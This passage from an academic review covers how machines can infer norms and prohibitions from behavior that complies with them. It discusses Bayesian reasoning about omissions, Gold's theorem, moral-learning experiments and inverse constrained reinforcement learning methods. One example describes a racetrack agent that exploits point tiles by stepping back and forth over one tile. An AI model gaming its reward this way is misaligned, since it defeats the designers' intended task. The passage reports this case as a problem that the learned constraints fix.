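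Conduct may also fail to reveal whether an agent has met a duty or violated it. In one of Shehab and colleagues' examples from 2025, a robot has to stack blocks first in arrangement $a$ and then in arrangement $b$, without passing through a forbidden arrangement $d$. The true machine has four nodes, including one the robot enters after succeeding and another it enters after a violation. In both, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random, and its conduct looks the same after a violation as after a success. When the learner allowed up to four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behavior. The smallest machine that fits has three nodes and merges success and violation into a single node.

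The method can recover a past event only if it changes what the agent does later. If people who break a promise apologize or make amends, their conduct is evidence that the promise mattered. If they carry on as though they had kept it, the learner can predict their conduct without keeping track of the promise.

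## What refraining does and does not reveal

Like a broken promise that nobody makes up for, a prohibition that everybody respects may leave no trace in people's conduct.

Suppose a shop has an unmarked door to a back room, and a year of recordings shows no customer opening it. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Opening the door is forbidden, and customers know that the room is for staff.
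- It is impossible, because the door is locked.
- It is unattractive, because anyone can guess that the room holds only empty boxes.
- Nobody has thought of it, because the door looks like part of the wall.
- The option never came up, because no customer in the recordings got to that end of the shop.

Different explanations for why customers leave a door closed can predict the same recordings. An inverse reinforcement learning system can give opening the door a low reward, but that reward fits equally well whether opening it is forbidden or permitted but dull. The two cases differ only in what would happen if a customer had a reason to go in.

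Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let $q$ be the chance that a customer would open the door on a given visit if the rules allowed it, and suppose that customers never break a rule. After $n$ visits in which nobody opens the door, the odds that opening it is forbidden rather than permitted have grown by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is 0.1, 29 visits favor the prohibition by more than 20 to 1. If $q$ is 0.001, reaching that ratio takes about 3,000 visits. If $q$ is zero, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however long the learner watches.

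So an omission can be strong evidence, but the recordings do not reveal $q$, which concerns what people would do under a rule that may not be in force. In the garden example, the learner could infer something from a thousand trips without a crossing only because it knew how much time each crossing would have saved.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to the purpose of norms. A reinforcement learner finds out what is good or bad by trying things, but nobody should have to stab someone to learn that it is wrong. They argue that people have norms so that nobody has to experience every action in every situation, since some actions are forbidden and should not be experienced. This is too narrow for norms in general, because trying to cut in line would do little damage, but it fits grave prohibitions well. When everyone obeys such a prohibition, a camera records neither the forbidden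 act nor anyone's objection to it.

### Learning from permitted examples alone

Language researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. Children mostly hear correct sentences, and many researchers think that nobody reliably tells them which strings of words are not sentences. A child could therefore settle on a language that contains all of English plus strings such as "Kicked Mary the boy", and nothing she heard would correct her. People usually connect this puzzle with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, warns that the two are logically distinct and that many cognitive scientists have misread the theorem.

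The theorem carries over to norms if permitted acts take the place of grammatical sentences. Suppose an orchard's owner has a rule about how many apples each visitor may take. The rule could be $L_1$ (at most one), $L_2$ (at most two) and so on, or $L_\infty$ (no limit). A learner watches visitors who never break the rule, and every permitted number eventually turns up. After each visit, the learner names a rule. It succeeds if at some point it names the right one and never changes its answer again.

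No learner can succeed for all of these rules and all such sequences of visits. Take any learner and show it visitors who take one apple each until it names $L_1$. Then add visitors who take two apples until it names $L_2$, then visitors who take three until it names $L_3$, and so on. If the learner never names $L_n$ at stage $n$, it fails in an orchard with a limit of $n$. Otherwise it changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on $L_\infty$, which is the right answer because every number has appeared.

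The difficulty comes from how the possible rules are nested, not from how complicated any of them is. Johnson points out that a class with a single language is trivially learnable, and so is an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence. Biases and strategies don't help, since the proof covers every learner. One strategy Johnson mentions amounts to dropping a broad hypothesis if none of 1,000 examples is one that only that hypothesis allows. This is an inference from omission, and it fails on the sequence in the proof because the decisive example comes later than that.

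Objections help a learner greatly because they serve as negative examples. An encyclopedia article, *Language identification in the limit*, explains that learners easily get around Gold's theorem if they also receive such examples. In the orchard, a learner could assume there is no limit until the owner scolds someone, and then assume the limit is one less than the smallest number that has drawn a scolding. If the owner eventually objects to every excessive number, the learner always ends up with the right answer. Learners that infer temporal logic formulas from compliant behavior alone get no negative examples.

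### When absence counts as evidence

Gold's criterion is strict because it requires success on every sequence, including those that seem designed to mislead. A probabilistic learner has an easier task because it assumes that examples arrive at random, with probabilities that depend on the true rule, and it only has to succeed with probability one. The theorem still holds, but the misleading sequences are so improbable that they don't count against the learner.

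Under random sampling, outcomes that never appear are informative. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a game. A friend has dice with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it would be an odd coincidence with the 10-sided die.

If a hypothesis $h$ allows $|h|$ equally likely outcomes, and all $n$ observations are among them, then

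$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

| Sides | Probability before rolling | Probability after 12 rolls below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 83% |
| 7 | 20% | 13% |
| 8 | 20% | 3% |
| 9 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.2% |

Under the size principle, the smallest of the nested hypotheses that fit the data is the most probable (if they were equally probable beforehand), and its lead grows with every example.

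The same numbers apply to an orchard with a limit between 6 and 10 apples, where 12 visitors have each taken five or fewer. The learner would assign a probability of 83% to a limit of six. But this calculation assumes that visitors are equally likely to take any permitted number. If they all brought bags that hold five apples, the record would be equally likely under all five limits, and the probability of each would stay at 20%. People's choices, unlike dice rolls, depend on what they want and can manage, so a learner that applies the size principle to conduct can infer a rule from what is only a preference or a small bag.

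The inference also depends on whether the examples show permitted acts or violations. Recorded conduct mostly shows permitted acts, so the principle favors the smallest set of permissions that fits them, and a learner that relied on it alone would classify walking backward through a shop as forbidden. Examples of violations instead favor the narrowest prohibition.

### How people learn rules from a few violations

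Psychologists have mostly studied learning from violations. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used the size principle in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* to explain why people interpret rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. For instance, a rule against breaking promises usually forbids people to break their own promises but doesn't require them to prevent others from breaking theirs.

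*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes the basic design, in which participants saw examples of people violating a rule and then judged new cases. If every example showed someone causing a certain outcome by acting, participants extended the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent the outcome. To teach participants that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the violations.

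Suppose that, under the broader rule, half of the violations anyone pointed out would be failures to prevent the outcome. Each example in which someone caused the outcome then doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, so three such examples favor it by 8 to 1, but one favors it by only 2 to 1. Yet *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single intentional violation was enough for participants in the 2016 research to infer the narrow rule. People seem to expect narrow rules before they see any examples.

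That expectation might be innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people learn it, because most of the rules they meet forbid acts, and they tested this idea in three studies:

- Participants learned three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the broader kind were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing an outcome too.
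- Learning three broad rules had a stronger effect on expectations than learning one.
- Participants who had seen laws that punish even accidents were more likely to interpret a new rule in that way than participants who had seen laws against acts.

These results show that experience can shift the expectation, though not that experience created it.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked how people work out whom a rule applies to. They showed violations of an unfamiliar rule to 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8, with examples drawn from one of two invented groups. Adults and children aged 7 and 8 adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence about whether the rule covered only that group. Children aged 5 and 6 thought it covered everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children inferred inclusive rules more often than an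 unbiased Bayesian model would, so the size principle only partly describes their inferences.

### Acts that no rule mentions

Most possible acts fall under none of the rules people are taught, so a learner needs what philosophers call a closure principle to classify them. One such principle is natural liberty, which permits whatever is not forbidden, and another is residual prohibition, which forbids whatever is not permitted.

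Nichols and Gaus (2018) predicted in *Unspoken Rules* that people would choose between these principles based on how they had been taught the rules. In one study, participants read about a farm with a short list of rules for mice. Some learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others learned that mice may not enter them. When asked about the green barn, the first group inferred that mice may not enter it, and the second group inferred that they may. Participants who had learned one permission and one prohibition still tended toward liberty, but the tendency weakened when the act might do harm.

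Participants in the experiments in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) relied on the teacher's silence, assuming that whoever wrote the rules knew them all and chose informative ones. Several explained that a rule would have mentioned the green barn if it were off limits. People who learned permissions did not always infer that everything else was forbidden. In two of the studies, with 114 and 49 participants, their answers did not differ significantly from chance, while people who had learned prohibitions reliably inferred that anything not prohibited was allowed.

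Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the barn experiment and added rules about what mice must do. They tested 120 adults, 40 for each kind of rule, and 103 children aged 4 to 6.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' average rating of entering the green barn (1 = not permissible, 6 = permissible) | Children who said entering it was okay |
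|---|---|---|
| Mice may enter | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not enter | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must enter | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

Children tended to treat a list of duties as a list of everything a mouse may do. Adults did not, although their average rating of 4.02 was not significantly above the scale's midpoint. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children in the same age range, also found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about unmentioned acts until age 5. Stegall and colleagues add that adults in cultures with stricter norms might be less inclined than their American participants to assume that unmentioned acts are permitted. Whether a machine should make that assumption is therefore a substantive choice, which may reasonably depend on how much harm an unmentioned act could do.

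Customers who walk past a shop's back room would also walk past it if they were free to enter, so their staying out doesn't show that the room is off limits. Unlike those customers, a teacher explaining which buildings are off limits is trying to convey the rules and would have a reason to mention the green barn if it were one of them, so leaving it out suggests that people may enter it.

### What the experiments leave out

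In all of these experiments, participants read stated rules or saw labeled violations, so none had to infer a rule from conduct alone. May similarly argues that *Rational Rules*, the 2021 book in which Nichols sets out the theory, relies mostly on evidence about what parents or society call a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. *Learning social rules* objects that people can also ask what a moral rule is for and change it when it serves that purpose badly, as legislators do when they close a loophole.

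Such labels can be very brief. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, which found that explicit moral instruction is rare and usually consists of "no!" or "don't!". These words explain a rule poorly, but they provide the kind of negative example that Gold's learners lack. A machine that hears people object to one another is therefore much better placed to learn their norms than one that only sees what they do.

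Moral nativists doubt that even labeled examples are enough. They hold that some moral knowledge is innate because children end up with richer rules than their evidence supports. They have three main objections to Nichols:

- The theory presupposes the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, along with the list of candidate rules, and does not explain how children acquire them.
- It shows that children could learn rules statistically, while nativists usually argue that this is improbable, not that it is impossible.
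- Its rules are too simple. Children also come to understand self-defense, provocation, negligence and the duty to rescue, which require comparing what someone did with what they could have done.

The last objection is the hardest to answer with existing experiments, which test one or two distinctions at a time. For a machine, the first objection may matter more, because engineers would have to supply the concepts and candidate rules. A learner whose list of rules doesn't distinguish causing harm from allowing it cannot learn that people draw this distinction, however many examples it is given.

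### An unbroken vase

Refraining can leave a trace, and the best example requires no labels. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room where a person, Alice, has lived for some time. Alice tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. If she had not cared about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer from the intact vase that she did care.

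Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room, one of which goes straight through the vase. If Alice were indifferent and chose at random, the vase would have a $1/2^{10}$ chance of surviving ten crossings, or about one in a thousand. If she cared, it would almost certainly survive. Finding the vase intact after ten crossings therefore favors the hypothesis that she cares by about 1,000 to 1. It is no evidence of whether she minds walking on the carpet, because the carpet would be in the same condition either way.

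Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It takes the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts and considers every sequence of events that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in Alice's reward function. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, with an initial bias toward moderate values. The robot then maximizes a combination of this inferred reward and the one that Alice specified.

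The new algorithm was compared in small simulated rooms with two methods that penalize change, one for altering features of the room and the other for making states harder to reach. All three protected a vase near Alice's usual route. In another room, a toy train moved by itself, and the method that penalizes altered features immediately broke it to keep it in place. The other two methods left the train alone. In a third room, the basket held two apples that had not been there when Alice started. The new algorithm inferred that she wanted apples and kept picking them, while the change-penalizing methods did not.

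The inference depends on several assumptions, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic:

- The robot knows how the world works. It has to know that vases break when someone walks into them and do not mend themselves, or it can't tell whether anyone took care.
- Designers have already chosen the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases.
- Alice is noisily rational, as in standard IRL.
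- The robot has a rough idea of how long she has been there. If it thinks she has taken only one or two steps, it learns very little.

If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been in the room, it treats the intact vase as stronger evidence than it is, which at worst makes it too careful. The same mistake also makes its inferences about what she wants done less accurate. If it wrongly believes she had 100 steps and picked only two apples, she will seem not to care much about apples.

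The method fails with a second vase, which stands far from Alice's route but directly in the robot's path. When the robot was given Alice's starting point, it inferred almost nothing about this vase, since no sensible route would have taken her near it, and broke it on the way to the door. Both change-penalizing methods left the vase intact because they apply something like residual prohibition, avoiding changes whether or not there is evidence that anyone minds.

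When the robot did not know where Alice had started and treated every position as equally likely, it avoided the second vase too. Some of the routes it imagined for her went through the vase, so the vase's survival seemed to show that she had taken care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues present this as a benefit of uncertainty, and the robot did behave better. But although its conclusion was right, if Alice had started in the far corner, she never had an opportunity to break the vase, so the vase's survival was not evidence of care.

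The method also needs acts that leave lasting marks. A broken vase stays broken, so its condition shows whether anyone has broken it, but cutting in line or telling a lie may leave no physical trace. Even when an act would leave a mark, avoiding it may reflect only a preference, since Alice would do no wrong by breaking her own vase. Shah and colleagues note that the method would also miss things people care about but have never had to protect, such as oxygen in the air.

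### Opportunity, ability, awareness and motive

The two vases differ in opportunity, which is one of four conditions that together determine $q$, the chance that people would do something if the rules allowed it. The person must have had the opportunity, been able to act, been aware of the option and had enough motive to take it. If each probability takes the earlier conditions as given, then

$$q = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{awareness}) \times P(\text{motive}).$$

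Suppose half of all customers pass the door to the shop's back room, the door is unlocked 80% of the time, one in ten passersby notices it, and one in twenty of those who notice it would like to look inside. Then $q$ is 0.002, and it takes about 1,500 visits without an entry to favor a prohibition by 20 to 1. If a sign on the door said the room contained a toilet, everyone who passed might notice it, and one in five might want to use it. With $q$ at 0.08, 36 such visits would be enough.

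This calculation treats visits as independent, which they often aren't, since a locked door tends to stay locked. Suppose the learner begins with a 35% probability that entry is forbidden, 35% that it is permitted and possible, and 30% that the door is always locked. More visits can rule out the second possibility but can't distinguish between the other two, so the probability of a prohibition never rises above 54%. Seeing an employee walk through the door would help the learner more than watching customers walk past it for another year.

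Even when all four conditions hold, what holds people back could be fear of the manager and not a moral norm.

Motive is usually the hardest condition to establish, because the learner has to infer what people want from the same conduct it uses to infer the prohibition. This is easier when the learner knows someone's goal and sees them pass up a shortcut to it, and algorithms for inferring prohibitions use such cases. Most people have no motive to violate the most serious prohibitions. If one dinner in a million would end in a stabbing without a prohibition, a learner would have to watch about three million peaceful dinners before the evidence favored a prohibition by 20 to 1, whereas children learn the rule much sooner because somebody tells them.

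## Inferring prohibitions from shortcuts not taken

A learner that knows people's goal can calculate how often they would take a shortcut if they were free to, and therefore how surprising it is that they don't. Suppose walkers cross a park to reach a bus stop. Cutting across the lawn costs them 2 in time and effort, and keeping to the path costs 4. With $\beta = 1$ and no rule about the lawn, a walker keeps to the path with probability

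$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.12.$$

The chance that ten walkers in a row all keep to the path is then about 6 in ten billion. If the lawn is off limits and walkers respect that, the chance is 1. Ten such walks therefore favor a prohibition by about 1.7 billion to 1. A year of recordings of a closed door might provide no such evidence.

This strong result depends entirely on how burdensome walkers find the path and the shortcut. Suppose the path runs beside a lake and walkers enjoy the view, which makes the path less burdensome.

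| Value of the view | Chance that a free walker takes the path | Chance that ten free walkers all do | Odds in favor of a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 6 in ten billion | 1.7 billion to 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98% | 1.03 to 1 |

In the last row, the same ten walks are almost no evidence for or against a prohibition. A learner that accounted for the bus stop but not the view would still calculate odds of 1.7 billion to 1 in favor of a prohibition, and each further walker would raise those odds even though no such rule exists.

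### The algorithm

Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into an algorithm called maximum likelihood constraint inference. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a model of the environment that includes the demonstrators' goal, as a reward function, but not the unknown constraints.
2. Predict how a noisily rational agent with that goal would behave if nothing else limited it.
3. Find the constraint that rules out the most predicted behavior without ruling out any demonstration.

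The third step follows from the likelihood. For a set $D$ of $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ and a constraint $C$,

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory respects the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A single violation makes the whole product zero. Constraints that every demonstration respects all have the same product, so they differ only in $Z(C)$, and the smaller it is, the better the constraint explains the data. If $F(C)$ is the share of predicted behavior that the constraint rules out, adding it multiplies the likelihood by

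$$\frac{1}{(1 - F(C))^N}.$$

This is the factor from the closed-door example, with $F(C)$ in place of $q$. Unlike $q$, the learner can compute $F(C)$ from the goal. For the lawn, $F(C)$ is 0.88.

A learner that could choose any set of constraints would forbid every step that nobody happened to take, because each extra ban can only raise the likelihood of the observed behavior. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment. At each round, their greedy algorithm adds the ban that rules out the most behavior still predicted, and it stops when the next ban would improve the fit too little.

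Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted distribution of trajectories from the observed one. A ban that rules out a share $F$ of the remaining predictions lowers the divergence by $-\ln(1-F)$. They required an improvement of at least 0.1, so a ban has to rule out at least about 9.5% of the remaining predictions to be added.

We can illustrate the search by adding a flower bed and a muddy ditch. Crossing the flower bed lowers a walker's reward by 3, and crossing the ditch lowers it by 9. Every recorded walker still takes the path, and there is no view.

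| Route | Cost | Predicted share at the start | After a ban on the lawn | After a ban on the flower bed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 | 66% | – | – |
| Flower bed | 3 | 24% | 73% | – |
| Path | 4 | 9% | 27% | 99.3% |
| Ditch | 9 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The algorithm infers a ban on the lawn, then one on the flower bed, and then stops, because a ban on the ditch would rule out only 0.7% of the behavior it still predicts. The park may well forbid climbing through the ditch, but people would avoid it even without a rule.

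Adding bans one at a time can miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ rounds the chosen bans rule out at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ times as much predicted behavior as the best set of $i$ bans. That fraction is 75% for two bans and never falls below about 63%.

The stopping rule uses the same threshold however many demonstrations there are, so a ban that rules out 5% of predicted behavior never passes, even though 1,000 compliant demonstrations would favor it by more than $10^{22}$ to 1. A designer can lower the threshold as demonstrations accumulate, but a low threshold with few demonstrations leads to inferring bans that don't exist.

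### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where agents moved from one bottom corner to the other and preferred short routes. The true environment had forbidden cells, a forbidden direction of movement and a forbidden type of terrain. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm identified constraints of each kind, all of them correct. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right along the bottom of the grid would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

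They also varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, yet a large share of the inferred constraints were false. As with rewards, a good fit to recorded conduct did not show whether the inferred rules were right.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle in it. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned the volunteers' goal by applying ordinary IRL to walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered, but avoiding those made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but risked more such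 errors.

The algorithm cannot distinguish a rule from an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include whatever is "infeasible or prohibited". In their example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below a certain acceleration because its engine can't produce more. The output lists both as the same kind of constraint.

### Constraints as neural networks

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of where each action leads. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements and gave the field its name. The paper illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, and the simulator in which the machine trains contains no lion. An expert takes the upper bridge. A learner that knows the goal can infer from the expert's longer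 route that the lower bridge is to be avoided, without ever learning about the lion.

In place of a list of bans, they train a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that gives each step a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two tasks. An agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while staying within the steps that the network currently allows. The researchers then adjust the network in the direction

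$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations, the $\hat\tau_j$ are the agent's own trajectories, and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores along a trajectory. Where the agent behaves as the demonstrator did, the two terms cancel. Where it takes a shortcut that the demonstrator avoided, only the second term remains, and the score of the shortcut falls. An extra term pulls all scores toward 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.

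One test used a racetrack with golden tiles worth 3 points each. An agent that maximized points stepped back and forth over one tile, while the expert drove around the track as the designers intended. With the learned constraints, the agent matched the expert. Two simulated robots also learned not to go backward past a certain line, although moving backward was easier for them and earned the same reward. A simpler method adapted from imitation learning did equally well on these tests.

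The methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints to two other robots, one with a different body and goal and one with two disabled legs. With the constraints from their own method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With those from the simpler method, the robots also committed no violations, but the constraints forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than ones that ignored the constraint and lost reward for violating it. An absence of violations is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right prohibition, since a robot can also avoid violations by hardly moving.

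Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then built a common set of tests with five simulated robots and a highway. Anwar and colleagues' method did much worse here, with policies that broke the true constraint in 40%, 0%, 73%, 19% and 88% of runs on the five robots. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant that learns a probability distribution over constraints and makes the agent satisfy every constraint sampled from it. This variant broke the true constraint in 0%, 2%, 39%, 7% and 59% of runs on the same robots.

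The highway comes closest to a setting with social rules. Liu and colleagues note that drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and following distance partly because of social norms. They built 3,041 driving scenes from recordings of real traffic, and their method broke a speed limit of 40 meters per second in 24% of runs and a minimum distance of 20 meters in 31%. However, the demonstrations came from artificial drivers trained to obey those two limits. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe, so limits inferred from human demonstrations could not have been checked. Anyone who applied these methods to moral norms would face the same problem.

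### Inventing the tempting alternative

An agent that learns constraints by trial and error has to try the shortcuts before it learns to avoid them. This is harmless in a simulator, but anywhere else it means committing the violations that the constraints are meant to prevent. Methods that learn from fixed recordings avoid these trials, but the main one, ICSDICE, needs recordings of possible violations as well as good examples.

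Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing alternatives instead. They fit a model of how actions change the state, using only compliant demonstrations. They then randomly alter the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and use the model to predict the resulting states. If the altered sequence would earn more reward than the demonstrator's own, including an estimate of the reward that would follow, they treat it as a likely violation and train a neural network to mark it as off limits. Glen Chou and two other colleagues had already used higher-reward alternatives in this way in 2018, though for a more restricted kind of problem.

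Suppose the demonstrator's behavior earns the most reward that the constraints allow. Any alternative that would earn more must then break at least one constraint, because otherwise the constraints would have allowed a higher reward.

Zhang and colleagues combine this with a mathematical test of whether the demonstrations are consistent with a proposed constraint. At a constrained optimum, a constraint's multiplier is positive only where the constraint is holding the agent back. A demonstrator who stops just short of a wall, even though going farther would earn more reward, therefore reveals where the wall is.

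They compared the method with ICSDICE, which had the extra data, in four simulated mazes. The overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (the area in both divided by the area in either) averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE. For both methods, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden, so the overlap measures how well a method locates a forbidden region, not how well it estimates the region's size. A planner using the method's maps broke the true constraint on 4–9% of steps, compared with 14–21% using ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the planner broke the constraint on up to 6% of steps because it cut across corners.

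In tests on five simulated robots, ICSDICE and the other methods received 50,000 steps of compliant demonstrations and 200,000 recorded steps of mixed quality. The new method learned the constraint from the compliant demonstrations alone and had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. In the best case, the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step run fell from 87.5 to 2.8. The new method also earned more reward on two of the robots, but less on the other three.

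The proof assumes an optimal demonstrator, and a related experiment suggests that the inference is less accurate without one. Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a wall, so the learner had to infer only its position. It placed the wall at −2.98, close to the true position of −3.0. For another robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, it placed the same wall at −2.05. People are often far from optimal. If a walker takes the long way around because she doesn't know about a public gate, the proof's logic would imply that the gate is off limits.

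In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) do without the constraint altogether. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how closely a situation resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, the algorithm replaces the usual reward with a penalty and limits the value it can assign to any action. This is meant to steer the agent back toward familiar situations. People recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks by controlling simulated robots with a keyboard, and none of the demonstrations incurred any safety cost.

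| Task | Safety cost, unconstrained learner | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, unconstrained learner | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but the cost remained well above the people's cost of zero. On the last two tasks, the agent's reward was negative. Methods that do infer a constraint were no more dependable. On the first task, the best original setting of Anwar and colleagues' method had a cost of 62.6, about the same as its own learner without constraints (61.0). The variant by Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the cost of circling but failed at the buttons, where its reward fell to −14.1.

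These experiments use different tasks and measures, so they don't show whether SafeQIL or the counterfactual method is better. The two methods infer prohibitions from different evidence. SafeQIL discourages anything unfamiliar, which resembles the principle that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. The counterfactual method treats an unused alternative as possibly forbidden only if it would have earned more reward. If nobody in the park used a second path that was longer than the first, SafeQIL would discourage taking it, but the counterfactual method would not.

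### Whether ordinary IRL does as well

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is cumbersome because it searches over constraints, over the multiplier that enforces each one, and over policies, with each search nested inside the previous one. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) asked in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether the search over multipliers is necessary.

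In the standard approach, the agent maximizes $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the known reward, $c$ the learned cost of each step and $\lambda$ the multiplier. If the learner can choose any cost function in a set that contains every positive multiple of its members, then $\lambda c$ is also in the set, so the learner can drop $\lambda$ and find a $c$ of the right size directly. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this simplified problem has the same optimal value. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the whole problem is a case of ordinary IRL with part of the reward function already known.

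They tested this on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Basic IRL committed fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method on most summary measures. It usually also earned more reward before the first violation, though that difference was not always statistically significant. With some adjustments, such as a term that pushes the learned cost toward zero on the demonstrator's own steps, IRL did significantly better than their method on nearly every measure.

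Results varied a good deal between runs, and the two methods used different underlying reinforcement learning algorithms, which could account for part of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that IRL can be competitive, and they explicitly do not claim that it is always better.

Still, the result suggests that constraint inference may not learn differently enough from IRL to escape the objections to it. The important difference is what the learner already knows and how the learned cost is used afterward. A machine that adds this cost to its reward as a penalty will break the rule wherever it gains enough by doing so, as in the garden example. But a designer can also treat the learned cost as a label for forbidden steps, set the permitted total at zero and let the machine work out a new multiplier for each new place.

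Hugessen and colleagues recommend this second use and argue that rescaling the cost in this way loses nothing in transfer. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the first use. It proves that a learner needs fewer samples if it folds the constraint into a corrected reward, but that the correction may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself largely avoids this problem. The two papers are compatible, and together suggest that a designer can find a constraint with ordinary IRL but should not leave it in the form of a reward.

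### Where the knowledge of the goal comes from

Both sides of that comparison assume that the reward is known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. The field therefore makes the problem solvable by assuming that the learner can observe the reward, rather than by using evidence to resolve the ambiguity.

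The assumption is often reasonable for a robot, because an engineer can write down its goal, such as carrying a box somewhere. A learner modeling people has to get their goals from another source. Scobee and Sastry used observations of walkers from before the obstacle was there, and the same approach might work for a new rule. A learner could observe a café before and after a smoking ban, or a road before and after a speed limit. But the approach can't be used for norms against theft, because there are no recordings of people from before those norms existed.

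Without such a baseline, a learner might infer the goal from people who already follow the norm. IRL would then attribute their detour to a preference, perhaps by giving the path a value of 8. Once the reward includes that value, it accounts for the detour and leaves nothing for constraint inference to explain. Whether the learner finds a preference or a prohibition therefore depends on which inference comes first.

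### Demonstrators who slip

The likelihood also requires that no demonstration violate the constraint. If one walker in a thousand runs across the lawn to catch a bus, a ban on the lawn has a likelihood of zero, and the algorithm will infer a weaker rule or none. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the requirement. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps it in principle, although a neural network with scores between 0 and 1 applies it less strictly in practice.

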